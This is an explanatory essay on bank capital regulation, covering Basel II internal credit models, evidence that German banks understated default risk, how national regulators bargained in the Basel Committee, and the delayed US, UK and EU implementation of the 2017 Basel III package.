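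There was a good case for models. If the requirement is $2 for the strong company in the earlier example and $12 for the weak one, the bank has no reason to sell the safe loan and keep the risky one. The bank also stops overcharging safe borrowers to pay for capital their loans don't need. Banks had years of records on their customers, which no supervisor could match, and large banks were already using models to set prices and limits. Writing a finer table of weights would have taken the committee years, and bankers would have found gaps in it too.

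Supervisors could not check credit models the way they checked trading models, because a credit model produces only one result a year for each borrower, compared with 250 a year for a trading model. The safest borrowers almost never default, so their result is almost always the same.

### How a lower estimate lowers the requirement

The main number in a credit model is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. In the simpler version of Basel II's approach, the bank estimates this number and the rules set the others. For example, the rules assume that a bank loses 45% of an ordinary unsecured loan when a company defaults.

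Capital is there for bad years, and companies tend to default together in a recession. The formula therefore converts the bank's estimate into the share of similar borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The capital for each $100 lent is then

45% × (bad-year default rate − estimated probability of default) × adjustment

The bank subtracts its ordinary estimate because it is supposed to cover the losses of an average year from interest and provisions. The adjustment allows for the length of the loan and includes a general increase of 6%. For a loan of two and a half years to a large company, the formula gives these results:

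| Estimated probability of default | Bad-year default rate | Capital for each $100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.7% | $1.46 |
| 0.10% | 3.4% | $2.51 |
| 0.16% | 4.8% | $3.29 |
| 0.38% | 8.3% | $5.19 |
| 0.49% | 9.7% | $5.85 |

A bank that reports a default probability of 0.38% when the true figure is 0.49% saves 66 cents of capital on each $100 of loans. An error of about the same size saves far more when the borrower is very safe. Reporting 0.04% instead of 0.16% saves $1.83 on each $100 and cuts the capital requirement by more than half. A low estimate therefore saves the most capital on the loans where supervisors see the fewest defaults.

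### What happened to German banks' estimates

Germany phased in the models, which let economists compare default estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not. From 2007, a bank that wanted to use models had to move its loans over one portfolio at a time, after supervisors had approved the model for each. The change could take up to five years. In the meantime, the bank also estimated default probabilities for the portfolios awaiting approval, but those loans stayed under the standard method, so the estimates did not affect its requirement.

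Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to compare the two groups. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted models, but these made about half of the loans. In the 2021 manuscript of the article, Behn and colleagues report these averages for the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012:

| | Estimate set the requirement | Estimate did not yet count |
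|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers who defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates of the probability of default were too low by about a third on loans where they set the capital requirement, and slightly too high on the other loans. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the economists also looked at firms that had a loan in each group from two different banks at the same time. Both banks were estimating the same firm's probability of default, so their estimates should have been similar. Yet the estimates that set a requirement were 22 to 29% lower than the others for the same firm in the same year. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement on a typical loan by about 13 to 17%.

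Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by estimated risk, then recalculated the capital requirement using actual default rates. The original requirement fell short of the recalculated one by much more for the loans with the lowest estimated risk.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 on the estimate | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
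|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | nearly 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This figure probably overstates how far the models underestimated defaults, because the period began with a deep recession, and a model meant for average years will give estimates that are too low in bad ones. But estimates under approved models stayed below actual defaults in every year to 2012, by which time the economy had recovered. The comparison within firms is more reliable, since both banks were judging the same firm in the same economy.

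Banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain. Those with total capital ratios below about 10% gave lower risk estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm, and so did banks that depended more on interest income. At banks with ratios above 16.7%, the shortfall disappeared. Only large banks used models, but the largest of the 45 gave higher estimates for the same firm than the others did.

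The banks underestimated the risk of new loans. By 2010, estimates of default for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for loans they already had, which supervisors would have noticed. When a loan moved under an approved model, its estimate did not change significantly. A supervisor approves the model but cannot check every judgement that goes into it, and a loan officer can leave out a doubt about a firm's managers.

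This could also have happened without anyone meaning to cheat. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm will offer it the cheapest loan and win the business, so the new loans on its books will be those its model misjudged. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they found that banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that someone at the bank knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from other records, for a small part of the sample, so this is useful evidence of intent but not proof, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, and they assessed models one at a time, with too few defaults in each to reveal a pattern.

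The published article claims less than the earlier drafts did. In 2014, Behn and colleagues wrote that complex regulation had "adversely affected" banks' credit risk, and a Cato Institute summary of an early draft said that their total credit risk had increased. The 2016 draft put the shortfall in banks' risk estimates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points and reported higher loan losses at banks under the new rules. The abstract of the 2022 article still says that banks understated risk, and did so more when they gained more from it, but not that total credit risk rose. The change is sensible because, in the 2021 manuscript, the losses that banks first recorded were almost the same for both groups of loans, at 0.51% and 0.49%, and a clear gap appeared only after later corrections to whole portfolios. The evidence shows that German banks had less capital behind these loans than the rules intended,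 but not that models made them lend more recklessly overall.

### When 32 banks judged the same borrowers

Looking beyond Germany, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large international banks' estimates of the risk of the same set of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. In the extreme cases, a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% could have reported as little as 8% or as much as 12%, depending on whose estimates it used. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

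Banks' estimates of default risk will inevitably differ somewhat when defaults are rare. Suppose every bank has lent to 500 companies whose true probability of default is 0.1% a year, and each bases its estimate on its own records for ten years. The average bank will see five defaults. By luck alone, about one bank in eight will see two or fewer, and about one in eight will see eight or more. An honest bank with two defaults would estimate 0.04%, and one with eight would estimate 0.16%. By the earlier table, the first needs $1.46 of capital for each $100 lent and the second $3.29. Real banks can narrow this gap by pooling their data, but it also widens because real defaults come in clusters.

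The committee's results fit this explanation fairly well. Banks differed most on governments, which almost never default, and least on companies, for which they have the most data. Honest disagreement could account for much of the spread in estimates for governments and other banks. But chance should make estimates too high about as often as too low, whereas the German estimates tended to be too low, which saved capital, and were further off at banks that were short of capital. Comparing banks with each other can't separate honest disagreement from a bias toward saving capital, because it doesn't check their estimates against later defaults.

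The committee also attributed part of the variation to differences between supervisors. This matters for competitive deregulation because a national supervisor approves its own banks' models and can let them hold less capital without changing any published rule. Foreign supervisors would find this hard to prove. But in its wider study of more than 100 banks, the committee found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned.

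### What Basel III changed

Basel III kept the models and surrounded them with limits that depend less on a bank's own judgement.

| | Before Basel III | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity | No separate minimum; about 2% in practice | 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5% |
| Tier 1 capital | 4% | 6%, plus the same buffer |
| Total capital | 8% | 8%, plus the same buffer |
| Leverage ratio | None | Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of total exposures |
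| Limit on models | A temporary floor based on the 1988 rules | 72.5% of the standard method |

The first three rows show percentages of risk-weighted assets. Common equity consists of ordinary shares and retained profits, which absorb losses unconditionally. Under the earlier accords, other instruments could make up a large part of tier 1, and investors paid little attention to them in the crisis. A bank may use up the buffer in a bad year, but must then restrict dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. The largest international banks need even more capital.

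The committee also ended the exemption for 364-day credit lines. Under the 2017 standard, most credit lines count at 40% whatever their term, and lines the bank can cancel at any time count at 10%. A 364-day line of $100 million to an unrated company, which needed no capital under the 1988 accord, now needs $3.2 million at the 8% minimum.

The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standard method, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of that figure. If the standard method gives $100 million and the bank's models give $50 million, the bank must use $72.5 million. At 8%, it then needs $5.8 million of capital instead of $4 million, which is 45% more. A bank whose models give $80 million is unaffected. The same package set higher minimums for some of the estimates used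 in the models. Banks lobbied against the floor, and several governments were slow to adopt it.

The German figures suggest that the floor would raise capital at banks with very low modelled totals but could miss a bank that understates the risk of a mixed portfolio. The standard method requires €8 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending to unrated companies, so the floor is €5.80. A bank with only the safest group of loans would have had to raise its capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults called for. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so it would not affect a bank with equal amounts in all four groups. That bank would need €6.50 by its own estimates, which is already above the floor, but €9.40 by actual defaults.

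The floor also brings back some of the old incentive to prefer riskier borrowers. Once a bank is at the floor, a further loan to an unrated company requires $5.80 of capital per $100, whatever risk the bank's models estimate.

### What a plain leverage ratio gets wrong

Some critics would go further and rely mainly on the leverage ratio, because estimates of risk can't lower the capital it requires. Under Basel III, banks need tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and 3% of total exposures, so the leverage ratio requires more capital when risk-weighted assets are less than half of total exposures. If a bank's models assign $100 of exposures a risk-weighted value of $25, the bank needs $1.50 of tier 1 capital under the risk-weighted minimum but $3 under the leverage ratio.

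On its own, however, the leverage ratio would require the same capital for equally large banks with very different risks. Suppose one bank has $70 of government bonds and $30 of company loans, and another has $100 of company loans. Each needs $3 of tier 1 capital. If 5% of the loans go bad and the banks recover nothing, the first loses $1.50 and survives, while the second loses $5 and fails. The first bank could also sell its bonds and lend the money to companies without adding capital, and its shareholders might well want it to. It would give up the assets easiest to sell in a panic. American supervisors had seen the same problem with their unweighted ratio before 1988.

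A leverage ratio also discards useful information in the banks' models. In Germany, approved models were better at telling defaulters from other borrowers than models still awaiting approval, even though the approved models' estimates were too low overall. The 32 banks in the committee's exercise also agreed closely on how to rank risks. This suggests that supervisors could trust the models' rankings more than their estimates of the level of risk, and might correct those levels themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that handing the models over to supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adjust their lending to exploit the supervisors' models too. They prefer simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, but they do not claim to have weighed the benefits of models, such as extra lending to safe firms, against the loss of capital.

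The simple ratio has a good record as a warning sign. Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that it predicted banks' share returns during the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did, and an earlier study that found the two about equally good at predicting American bank failures. But most countries did not then impose a leverage ratio, so their banks had little reason to manipulate it. The United States did impose one, and its banks found a way round it too. They moved vehicles off their balance sheets by selling outside investors notes that covered the vehicles' expected losses. By one estimate these notes were worth only 0.1% of the assets, and the banks kept nearly all the risk of a severe loss. Citigroup restructured two vehicles with $93 billion of paper this way, leaving less than $1 billion of such assets on its balance sheet. Basel III's leverage ratio therefore also counts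 off-balance-sheet credit lines and guarantees.

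## How national regulators bargain inside the Basel Committee

The output floor of 72.5% was a compromise among regulators who wanted a higher floor, a lower one or none. They reached it in private and by consensus, which is how the Basel Committee makes all its decisions. Its members have a duty to "promote the interests of global financial stability and not solely national interests", but each also supervises domestic banks that gain or lose from the outcome. The committee publishes no minutes, so for a long time outsiders could only guess whether that duty or the banks' interests mattered more. Leaks to a trade magazine have since let economists compare regulators' positions with what their banks wanted.

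### From working group to unanimous decision

Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, describe how the committee has made rules since the financial crisis:

1. The governments of the G20, a group of large economies, pick a problem, or the Financial Stability Board does, a body set up in 2009 after a G20 summit.
2. The committee forms a working group of national regulators, usually a separate one for each issue, to draft a proposal.
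3. The committee publishes the draft and allows three months for comments. Sometimes it also studies how the draft would change banks' capital requirements.
4. The regulators negotiate a final text that every member can accept. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee approve its major decisions.

Regulators depend on the third step because they can't work out a draft's exact effect on banks without the banks' help. The comments also show each regulator how the draft would affect foreign banks.

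In 2001 a committee of the German parliament recorded that the Basel Committee had never taken a vote. Members negotiate until nobody objects, so each has a veto. Suppose a rule benefits each of nine countries by 2 and harms a tenth by 1. The group would gain 17, but the tenth country can block the rule until the others soften it enough to remove its loss. A country with small banks might hesitate to block everyone else, so the veto probably matters most to countries with large banks.

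Edward Kane's *Basel II* (2006) argues that regulators bargain with their domestic industries both before and after they negotiate with each other. Before the talks, they privately agree with those industries on what they will not concede. They then return home and blame foreign regulators for the concessions they made. Kane thinks this is one reason the accords leave so many choices to national supervisors, who need something to offer their industries when they return.

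### Regulators and their largest banks

Haselmann and colleagues collected the positions of regulators from Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States on 30 proposals, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. For Basel III they also included the European Union. Their main source was Risk.net, a trade magazine that had apparently received leaks from people in the working groups or on the committee's staff. They filled gaps from parliamentary papers, officials' testimony and newspapers. The abstract loosely calls the data "leaked voting records", but the committee doesn't vote.

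The banks' positions were easier to find because the committee publishes their comments. The researchers scored each comment from strong opposition to strong support, and treated each country's largest bank by assets as its national champion. No champion supported any of the 30 proposals, so a regulator could at best hope that its champion would be indifferent.

| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed | Regulator did not oppose | Share opposed |
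|---|---|---|---|
| Did not oppose the rule | 0 | 53 | 0% |
| Opposed it about as much as foreign champions did | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Opposed it more than foreign champions did | 28 | 8 | 78% |

No regulator opposed a rule that its champion accepted. But regulators went along with 83 of the 119 rules that their champions opposed, or 70%, so they were not simply representing their largest banks. They objected mostly when a rule would hurt their own champion more than its foreign rivals, as the theory of competitive deregulation predicts. A regulator that merely disliked burdening banks would have objected just as often when all the champions faced the same burden.

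Each step in a champion's opposition, from neutral to weak or from weak to strong, raises the chance that its regulator objects to a proposed rule by 30 percentage points. The study's best-known figure, that a regulator is 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its champion does, is a looser version of this result. The 30-point estimate accounts for general differences between countries and between proposals. For the eight proposals that affected champions unevenly, the increase is 45 points. For the other 22, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

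Smaller banks had no such influence. Their positions often matched the champion's, but their views made no measurable difference once the champion's position is accounted for. Small German and French banks wanted tighter limits on internal models because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage, but European regulators defended the models. These regulators did not oppose all of Basel III's disclosure rules, which burden small banks more because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

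Haselmann and colleagues then compared each draft with the final rule. They counted 11 of the 30 proposals as watered down, with seven dropped, two substantially relaxed and two delayed. The 11 included all eight proposals that affected champions unevenly, but only three of the other 22. American and British regulators resisted rules that would hurt investment banks, while European regulators resisted higher capital requirements for lending.

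### Speeches and careers

A regulator and a bank in the same country might agree because both know their own market. To look for influence, the researchers examined whether regulators changed their tone after a draft appeared. They collected speeches from 2009 to 2016, around 2,000 by the count in their introduction and 1,500 in their description of the data, and used 1,439 in the main tests. Software sorted the sentences by topic and picked out those about regulation. The researchers then scored these sentences using a dictionary of positive and negative words:

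tone = (positive words − negative words) / total words

Regulators became about 6 percentage points less likely to speak favourably of regulation in the six months after the committee published a draft that their national champion bank opposed, compared with regulators whose champions had not opposed it. The drop was about 9 points for drafts that affected champions unevenly. The regulators' tone on other subjects did not change, so greater pessimism about the economy does not explain the drop.

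Haselmann and colleagues conclude that private interests, including the movement of people between banks and regulators, explain this pattern better than concern for national stability. Regulators might defend a champion because its failure would damage the whole country, but they followed their champions just as closely in countries where small banks had a larger share of the market. The officials' careers also mattered. On proposals that affected champions unevenly, the tone of officials who had worked at a large bank for more than five years followed the champion's position more closely than other officials' tone did.

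The first reason is fairly weak, because one huge bank can endanger a country even if small banks together do more of its lending. The second is better evidence, but it comes only from the speeches, not the leaked positions. Former bankers might also share the champion's view without expecting any reward, because they learned to think about risk the same way.

### How far to trust the leaks

Haselmann and colleagues coded a regulator as not opposed if they found no record of its position. Journalists are more likely to hear about a regulator fighting for its bank than about one quietly objecting that a draft is too weak, so the zero in the table's first row may partly reflect what people chose to leak. Also, only eight proposals affected champions unevenly, and the researchers identified them from their own scoring of the banks' comments.

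Some of the coding is questionable. The researchers list capital floors as dropped, although the committee adopted the output floor in 2017. Correcting this would leave the total at 11, since the final floor was still a compromise, but it would make the outcome look less severe. The word counts are also crude. The researchers classify one sentence as negative even though it is a reassurance that officials are checking a liquidity rule to make sure it has no "deleterious, unintended consequences".

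The study is apparently still a working paper. Its latest version, a set of conference slides titled *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), has the same main results. In the slides, the change in tone after drafts in general is less certain, but the change after drafts that affected champions unevenly is as large as before. The slides also credit Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England with a passage that the 2022 paper attributes to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve.

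Two economists who discussed the study at conferences liked the data but questioned the conclusions. Koetter (2021), in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, pointed out that the published draft is already the result of bargaining. If regulators settle many disputes in the working group, the study covers only those that remain. He also asked whether regulators might simply learn from the consultation, for example that a rule that barely affects American banks would destroy the business of European ones.

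Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, thought that a regulator and a bank might oppose a rule independently because they had similar information. He also objected to "watering down", since nobody knows whether a draft is right and a weaker final rule may be a correction. A veto can also prevent the shared mistakes that worried Romano. Such corrections are hard to rule out for any single proposal. But if regulators were only correcting mistakes, they should sometimes have objected to drafts that suited their national champions, and the leaks contain no such case.

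### A German official changes his mind

Haselmann and colleagues' main example of a regulator who changed sides is Andreas Dombret, who was responsible for bank supervision on the executive board of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. They quote him calling output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015 and, in November 2016, asking the committee not to introduce one.

The first quotation is misleading. In the original speech, *Shaken but not stirred?* (Dombret, 2015), the "reasonable approach" was to use several kinds of capital and liquidity rule together. But Dombret did support floors in the same passage, saying that the future floor would limit the problems with internal models. He was firmer in *Overshooting the mark?* (Dombret, 2016), an April speech to bankers in Hamburg. He told them that floors would be introduced and that it was pointless to criticise the basic idea,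 because the committee had already decided to limit the use of models.

Seven months later he opposed any output floor. In *"The new normal" in banking* (Dombret, 2016), he conceded that a floor would in theory stop banks from gaming their models, but said it would in practice make capital requirements less sensitive to risk. He thought the leverage ratio could deal with misuse of the models instead. The committee was then considering a floor of 60 or 80%, according to *Dombret outlines demands ahead of Basel negotiations*, a summary on the Bundesbank's website.

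Dombret also wanted the simpler credit model to assume that a bank loses 40% of an unsecured loan in a default instead of 45%, and he wanted to abolish the general increase of 6%. Together these changes would cut the capital required for such a loan by 16%, for example from $5.85 per $100 to $4.91. He asked for better treatment of German property loans too, on which losses had been low because German banks valued buildings cautiously.

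New information partly explains why Dombret changed his position. The governors had promised that completing Basel III would not significantly raise overall capital requirements, and Dombret had made a similar promise in April. By November, provisional studies suggested that requirements would rise significantly. That helps explain why he wanted a lighter package, but it is a weaker explanation for why he rejected the floor altogether. A floor makes requirements less sensitive to risk regardless of the studies' results, and he knew that when he supported it.

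Banks were also lobbying hard. On 28 November, as the committee met in Santiago, the French and German banking associations announced a joint letter to their finance ministers, described in FBF, BdB and VÖB's *Basel IV* (2016). In December the European Banking Federation's *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016) asked the committee's chairman to complete the reform without a floor. Both came after Dombret's speech, so they can't have caused his reversal, though banks had been making similar arguments for months. Dombret was a former banker, which fits the study's finding about careers. But his requests on property loans would also have helped Germany's savings banks, so he wasn't speaking only for the largest bank.

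His later account points to a third explanation, a bargaining tactic. In *Look ahead* (Dombret, 2017), he was ready to accept a floor of 72.5%. He said European representatives had wanted 70% and the Americans at least 80%. For every $100 of risk-weighted assets under the standard method, the American figure would have required at least $6.40 of capital instead of $5.80. He called the compromise "anything but the result Germany had been hoping for", but saw no reason to let the talks fail over 2.5 percentage points. He also said that tough negotiating had halved the increase in capital that German banks would have faced under the original proposals. A regulator who threatens to reject any floor may get a lower one, so his words in November 2016 may have overstated his objection.

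### Who reached the negotiators first

In *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009), the political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that large banks had already shaped Basel II by the time most others heard about it. His argument starts from the fact that the Basel Committee's agreements, unlike trade treaties, need no ratification. Groups that arrive late to the negotiations can't ask a legislature to reject the result, so early decisions are harder to undo. Each further year of work makes it harder to start again, which favours whoever reaches the negotiators first.

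In November 1997 the Institute of International Finance, a Washington-based group of major American and European banks, began pressing for Basel II to use banks' own credit models. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Basel Committee, had helped found the institute. William McDonough, who chaired the committee during the Basel II talks, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank. At a conference in September 1998, Bank of England staff still saw "significant hurdles" to using the models. The committee's first draft, in June 1999, had only a few paragraphs on the idea, but the second, in January 2001, set out a full method. By then the institute could list seven areas in which the committee had followed its advice.

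Small American banks and regulators in developing countries protested only after the second draft, when the main decision had been made. An official of an association of small American banks told Lall, "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage." When five large developing countries objected in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The committee made only minor changes to the credit rules after 2001.

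The committee promised in 1999 to keep overall capital at or above its existing level. Yet in one of its later studies, it estimated that requirements would fall by 7.1% to 26.7% at banks using the advanced models and rise by 1.7% at banks using the standard method. For the safest securitised bonds, the committee first proposed a risk weight of 20%, but by 2004 banks using models could apply 7%. This cut the capital required for $100 million of such bonds from $1.6 million to $560,000.

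Lall's sequence of events is persuasive evidence that lobbyists had access to regulators, but it can't show what regulators would have decided without the lobbying. Regulators had their own good reasons to try models, since the 1988 risk weights had encouraged regulatory arbitrage. His case for capture is stronger on the details of the rules, because changes to them repeatedly lowered the capital requirement. He also rejects the view that the United States simply imposed what suited it, because Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. Haselmann and colleagues likewise found that regulators paid little attention to smaller banks.

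### The tightening of 2010

Lall predicted in October 2009 that the same forces would prevent any meaningful increase in capital requirements. Fourteen months later the committee published Basel III, which more than tripled the common equity that banks needed. Euro area banks raised their capital ratios by more than five percentage points between 2008 and 2015, to around 15%, according to Dombret's Hamburg speech, though they did so partly by shrinking. Lall was wrong about the level of capital but closer to right about internal models, which survived the reform.

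The crisis probably caused most of the tightening. The committee worked in much the same way in 2004, when it was willing to let large banks' requirements fall, and in 2010, when it raised them sharply. By 2016, with the crisis further away, the governors were promising no significant further increase. Dombret warned in Hamburg that memories of the crisis were fading and that the will to complete the reforms might fade with them. Singer's account of regulators under political pressure predicts this pattern. The committee had also begun admitting large developing countries by 2010, but public anger in Europe and America is a more likely reason that it changed its mind about capital.

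The committee still deserves some credit. Public anger could make each government want safer banks, but it couldn't produce a common definition of capital or a common minimum. Without these, every regulator would have heard that its champion would lose business abroad. Haselmann and colleagues do not list Basel III's general capital framework among the proposals that members watered down, and it was not one of the eight that affected champions unevenly. The crisis made every government want more capital at the same time, which made it easier to agree on a rule for all their banks.

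### The case for a committee of technicians

Few legislators could negotiate a formula for credit risk, and regulators who meet four times a year can build knowledge that a diplomatic conference would lack. They can also discuss weak banks frankly in private without frightening depositors. Because they expect to face the same colleagues for years, they have a reason to keep their promises. Kane doubts this reason is very strong, because in a crisis an official's career and political support at home will matter more than a reputation abroad.

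The greatest practical advantage is that the committee's standards do not need ratification. If 28 legislatures had to approve a treaty and each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all would approve it is only about 24%. This assumes they decide independently, and a treaty need not wait for every country, but an agreement meant to level competition is much less useful if a major banking country stays out. The committee can also revise its standards without asking 28 legislatures to vote again, though it still took five years to get from the first draft of Basel II to the final text, and seven more after 2010 to complete Basel III.

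Hoshi adds that if every member has accepted a rule, they may all take it seriously at home. This is a fair defence of requiring unanimity, even though the requirement gives national champions more influence. But the requirement doesn't help countries outside the committee. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* describes their governments adopting standards that a select group of regulators wrote in private, for large and complex banks unlike most of the banks in those countries.

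Avoiding ratification also means that voters have less control over the negotiators and that the agreement is not legally binding. Kane notes that American officials could renegotiate the 1988 accord without direct approval from Congress, but they could not commit their successors to the result. In 2017 Dombret worried that the United States might not follow through, because it had helped negotiate Basel II but had not fully implemented it. He said that Germany could not agree to the new package unless the Americans implemented all of it. He could withhold Germany's consent until they promised to do so, but neither he nor the committee could enforce the promise.

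## How the 2017 rules were delayed and weakened in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The governors who completed Basel III in December 2017 expected countries to apply its last part from January 2022, but moved the date to January 2023 when the pandemic began. In early December 2026, the United States still had no final rule. Britain planned to start in January 2027, and the European Union had applied the rules on lending but had twice postponed those on trading. The Basel Committee could do little about these delays because its standards have no legal force.

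### Grades without penalties

The committee regularly publishes a list of which members have adopted each standard, so anyone can see which governments are behind. Since 2012 it has also organised peer reviews, in which a team of supervisors compares a member's rules with the standard, questions its officials and gives each part of the rules one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

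The Basel Committee issued its main grades for the EU and American versions of the 2010 accord in December 2014. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* rated the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest grade, which means that key provisions are missing. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* rated the American rules "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, because their gaps had only a limited effect on financial stability or fair competition. The grades for each part come from A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework* and American Banker's *US Mostly Complying with Basel Regime*.

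| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 parts | 7 parts |
| Largely compliant | 4 parts | 4 parts |
| Materially non-compliant | Internal models for credit risk | Securitisation; standard method for trading risk |
| Non-compliant | Risk that the other side of a derivative defaults | None |

Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* points out that the seven other jurisdictions reviewed by then, including China and Brazil, were all "compliant". This fits badly with Hoshi's defence of unanimity, that members take a rule seriously at home if they have all accepted it, because the Europeans and Americans had the most say over the accord but received the worst grades.

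The EU's grade carried no penalty. The committee welcomed the EU's promise to move closer to the standard, and the EU reported on its own progress in 2016 and 2017. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, which lists all the reviews as of December 2025, shows that no outside team had reviewed the EU's or the United States' risk-based capital rules again. Later reviews covered other standards, such as limits on how much a bank may lend to one borrower. Britain was "largely compliant" with those limits in December 2025, and Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that reviews of the 2017 package had begun.

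A review of this kind compares legal texts, so it would miss regulators approving banks' models too leniently. It also works poorly against delay. The committee made preliminary reviews of European and American rules in 2012, but reviewers can't grade rules that a government hasn't published.

Carney (2025), writing for the American Bankers Association, has a different complaint. He wants reviewers to judge "substance over form" and give the United States credit for its strict national rules. He has a point, since reviewers in 2014 found several American rules stricter than Basel's. But if strict rules in one area could make up for lax ones in another, each country would be free to relax the rules for the business where its national champion faces the most foreign competition.

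Investors are supposed to supply the pressure that the committee can't. Banks publish their capital ratios, and, as Simmons argued, foreign lenders may distrust a bank from a country with weak rules. Shareholders have less reason to want strict rules. Shares in EU banks fell significantly on news of the post-crisis rules for trading and lending, so investors apparently expected governments to apply the rules and the banks' shareholders to pay for them. Those shareholders are unlikely to complain when a government postpones such rules.

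### The American proposal of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when depositors fled after it sold bonds at a loss. American rules had let the bank leave out unrealised losses on its other bonds when calculating its capital. Four months later, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a version of the 2017 package. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work. The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise required common equity by 16% at the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

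Much of the increase came from trading and from operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The trading rules replace the old measure of risk, which takes a loss that the bank should rarely exceed and ignores how far losses could exceed it. Suppose a trading desk's five worst days out of 200 bring losses of $10 million, $11 million, $12 million, $30 million and $87 million. A measure of the old kind, set at the smallest of these five losses, gives $10 million. The new measure averages all five and gives $30 million.

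Parts of the agencies' proposal were stricter than Basel. Basel's standard method gives a home loan for 95% of the property's value a risk weight of 50%, while the agencies proposed 70%. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank would have needed $5.60 of capital for each $100 of such loans instead of $4.

Banks fought the proposal perhaps harder than any earlier capital rule. Their associations bought television advertisements, some during American football games, and threatened to sue. They warned that mortgages and small-business loans would become more expensive. Housing groups and renewable-energy developers objected to particular risk weights, which helped the banks because Congress responds more to complaints about first-time buyers than to complaints about trading desks. ABA Banking Journal (2025), the American Bankers Association's magazine, later described criticism from both sides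 of the political spectrum.

In September 2024 Barr outlined a softer version that would have raised capital requirements at the largest banks by 9%, but the agencies never issued it. He stepped down as vice chair in early 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, but remained a governor. His successor as vice chair, Michelle Bowman, started work on the proposal over again.

### The proposals of March 2026

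On 19 March 2026 the agencies replaced the 2023 draft with three new proposals. One would put the 2017 package into American rules for the largest banks, and another would revise the simpler rules for all other banks. The third would change the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The staff estimates for March 2026 in the table come from ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

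| | Banks covered | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | Affected holding companies | +16% |
| September 2024 outline | Banks subject to the surcharge | +9% |
| March 2026 proposals | Largest and most international banks | −4.8% |
| | Most other banks with over $100 billion in assets | −5.2% |
| | Smaller banks | −7.8% |

A large bank that needed $100 billion of common equity would have needed about $116 billion under the first plan and about $95 billion under the latest. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different groups of banks. The 4.8% reduction also combines the effects of the 2017 package and the lower surcharge, so it doesn't measure how far the American version of Basel III falls short of the original.

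The proposal is stricter than Basel on credit risk because American banks could no longer use their own models to calculate it. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Vice Chair Bowman calls this the most significant departure from the international standard and says it leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign peers. Foreign banks can still use their own models to lower their capital requirements by up to 27.5%, the most the output floor allows, while American banks could get no reduction.

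Other departures lower the requirement. American law forbids regulators to use credit ratings to set risk weights. For countries that bar ratings, Basel's standard method lets banks apply a 65% weight to a sound company only if its securities trade on an exchange. The agencies want a lower weight for sound unlisted companies too. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the weight on smaller banks' loans to companies would fall from 100% to 95%, which would cut the capital required for each $100 lent from $8 to $7.60.

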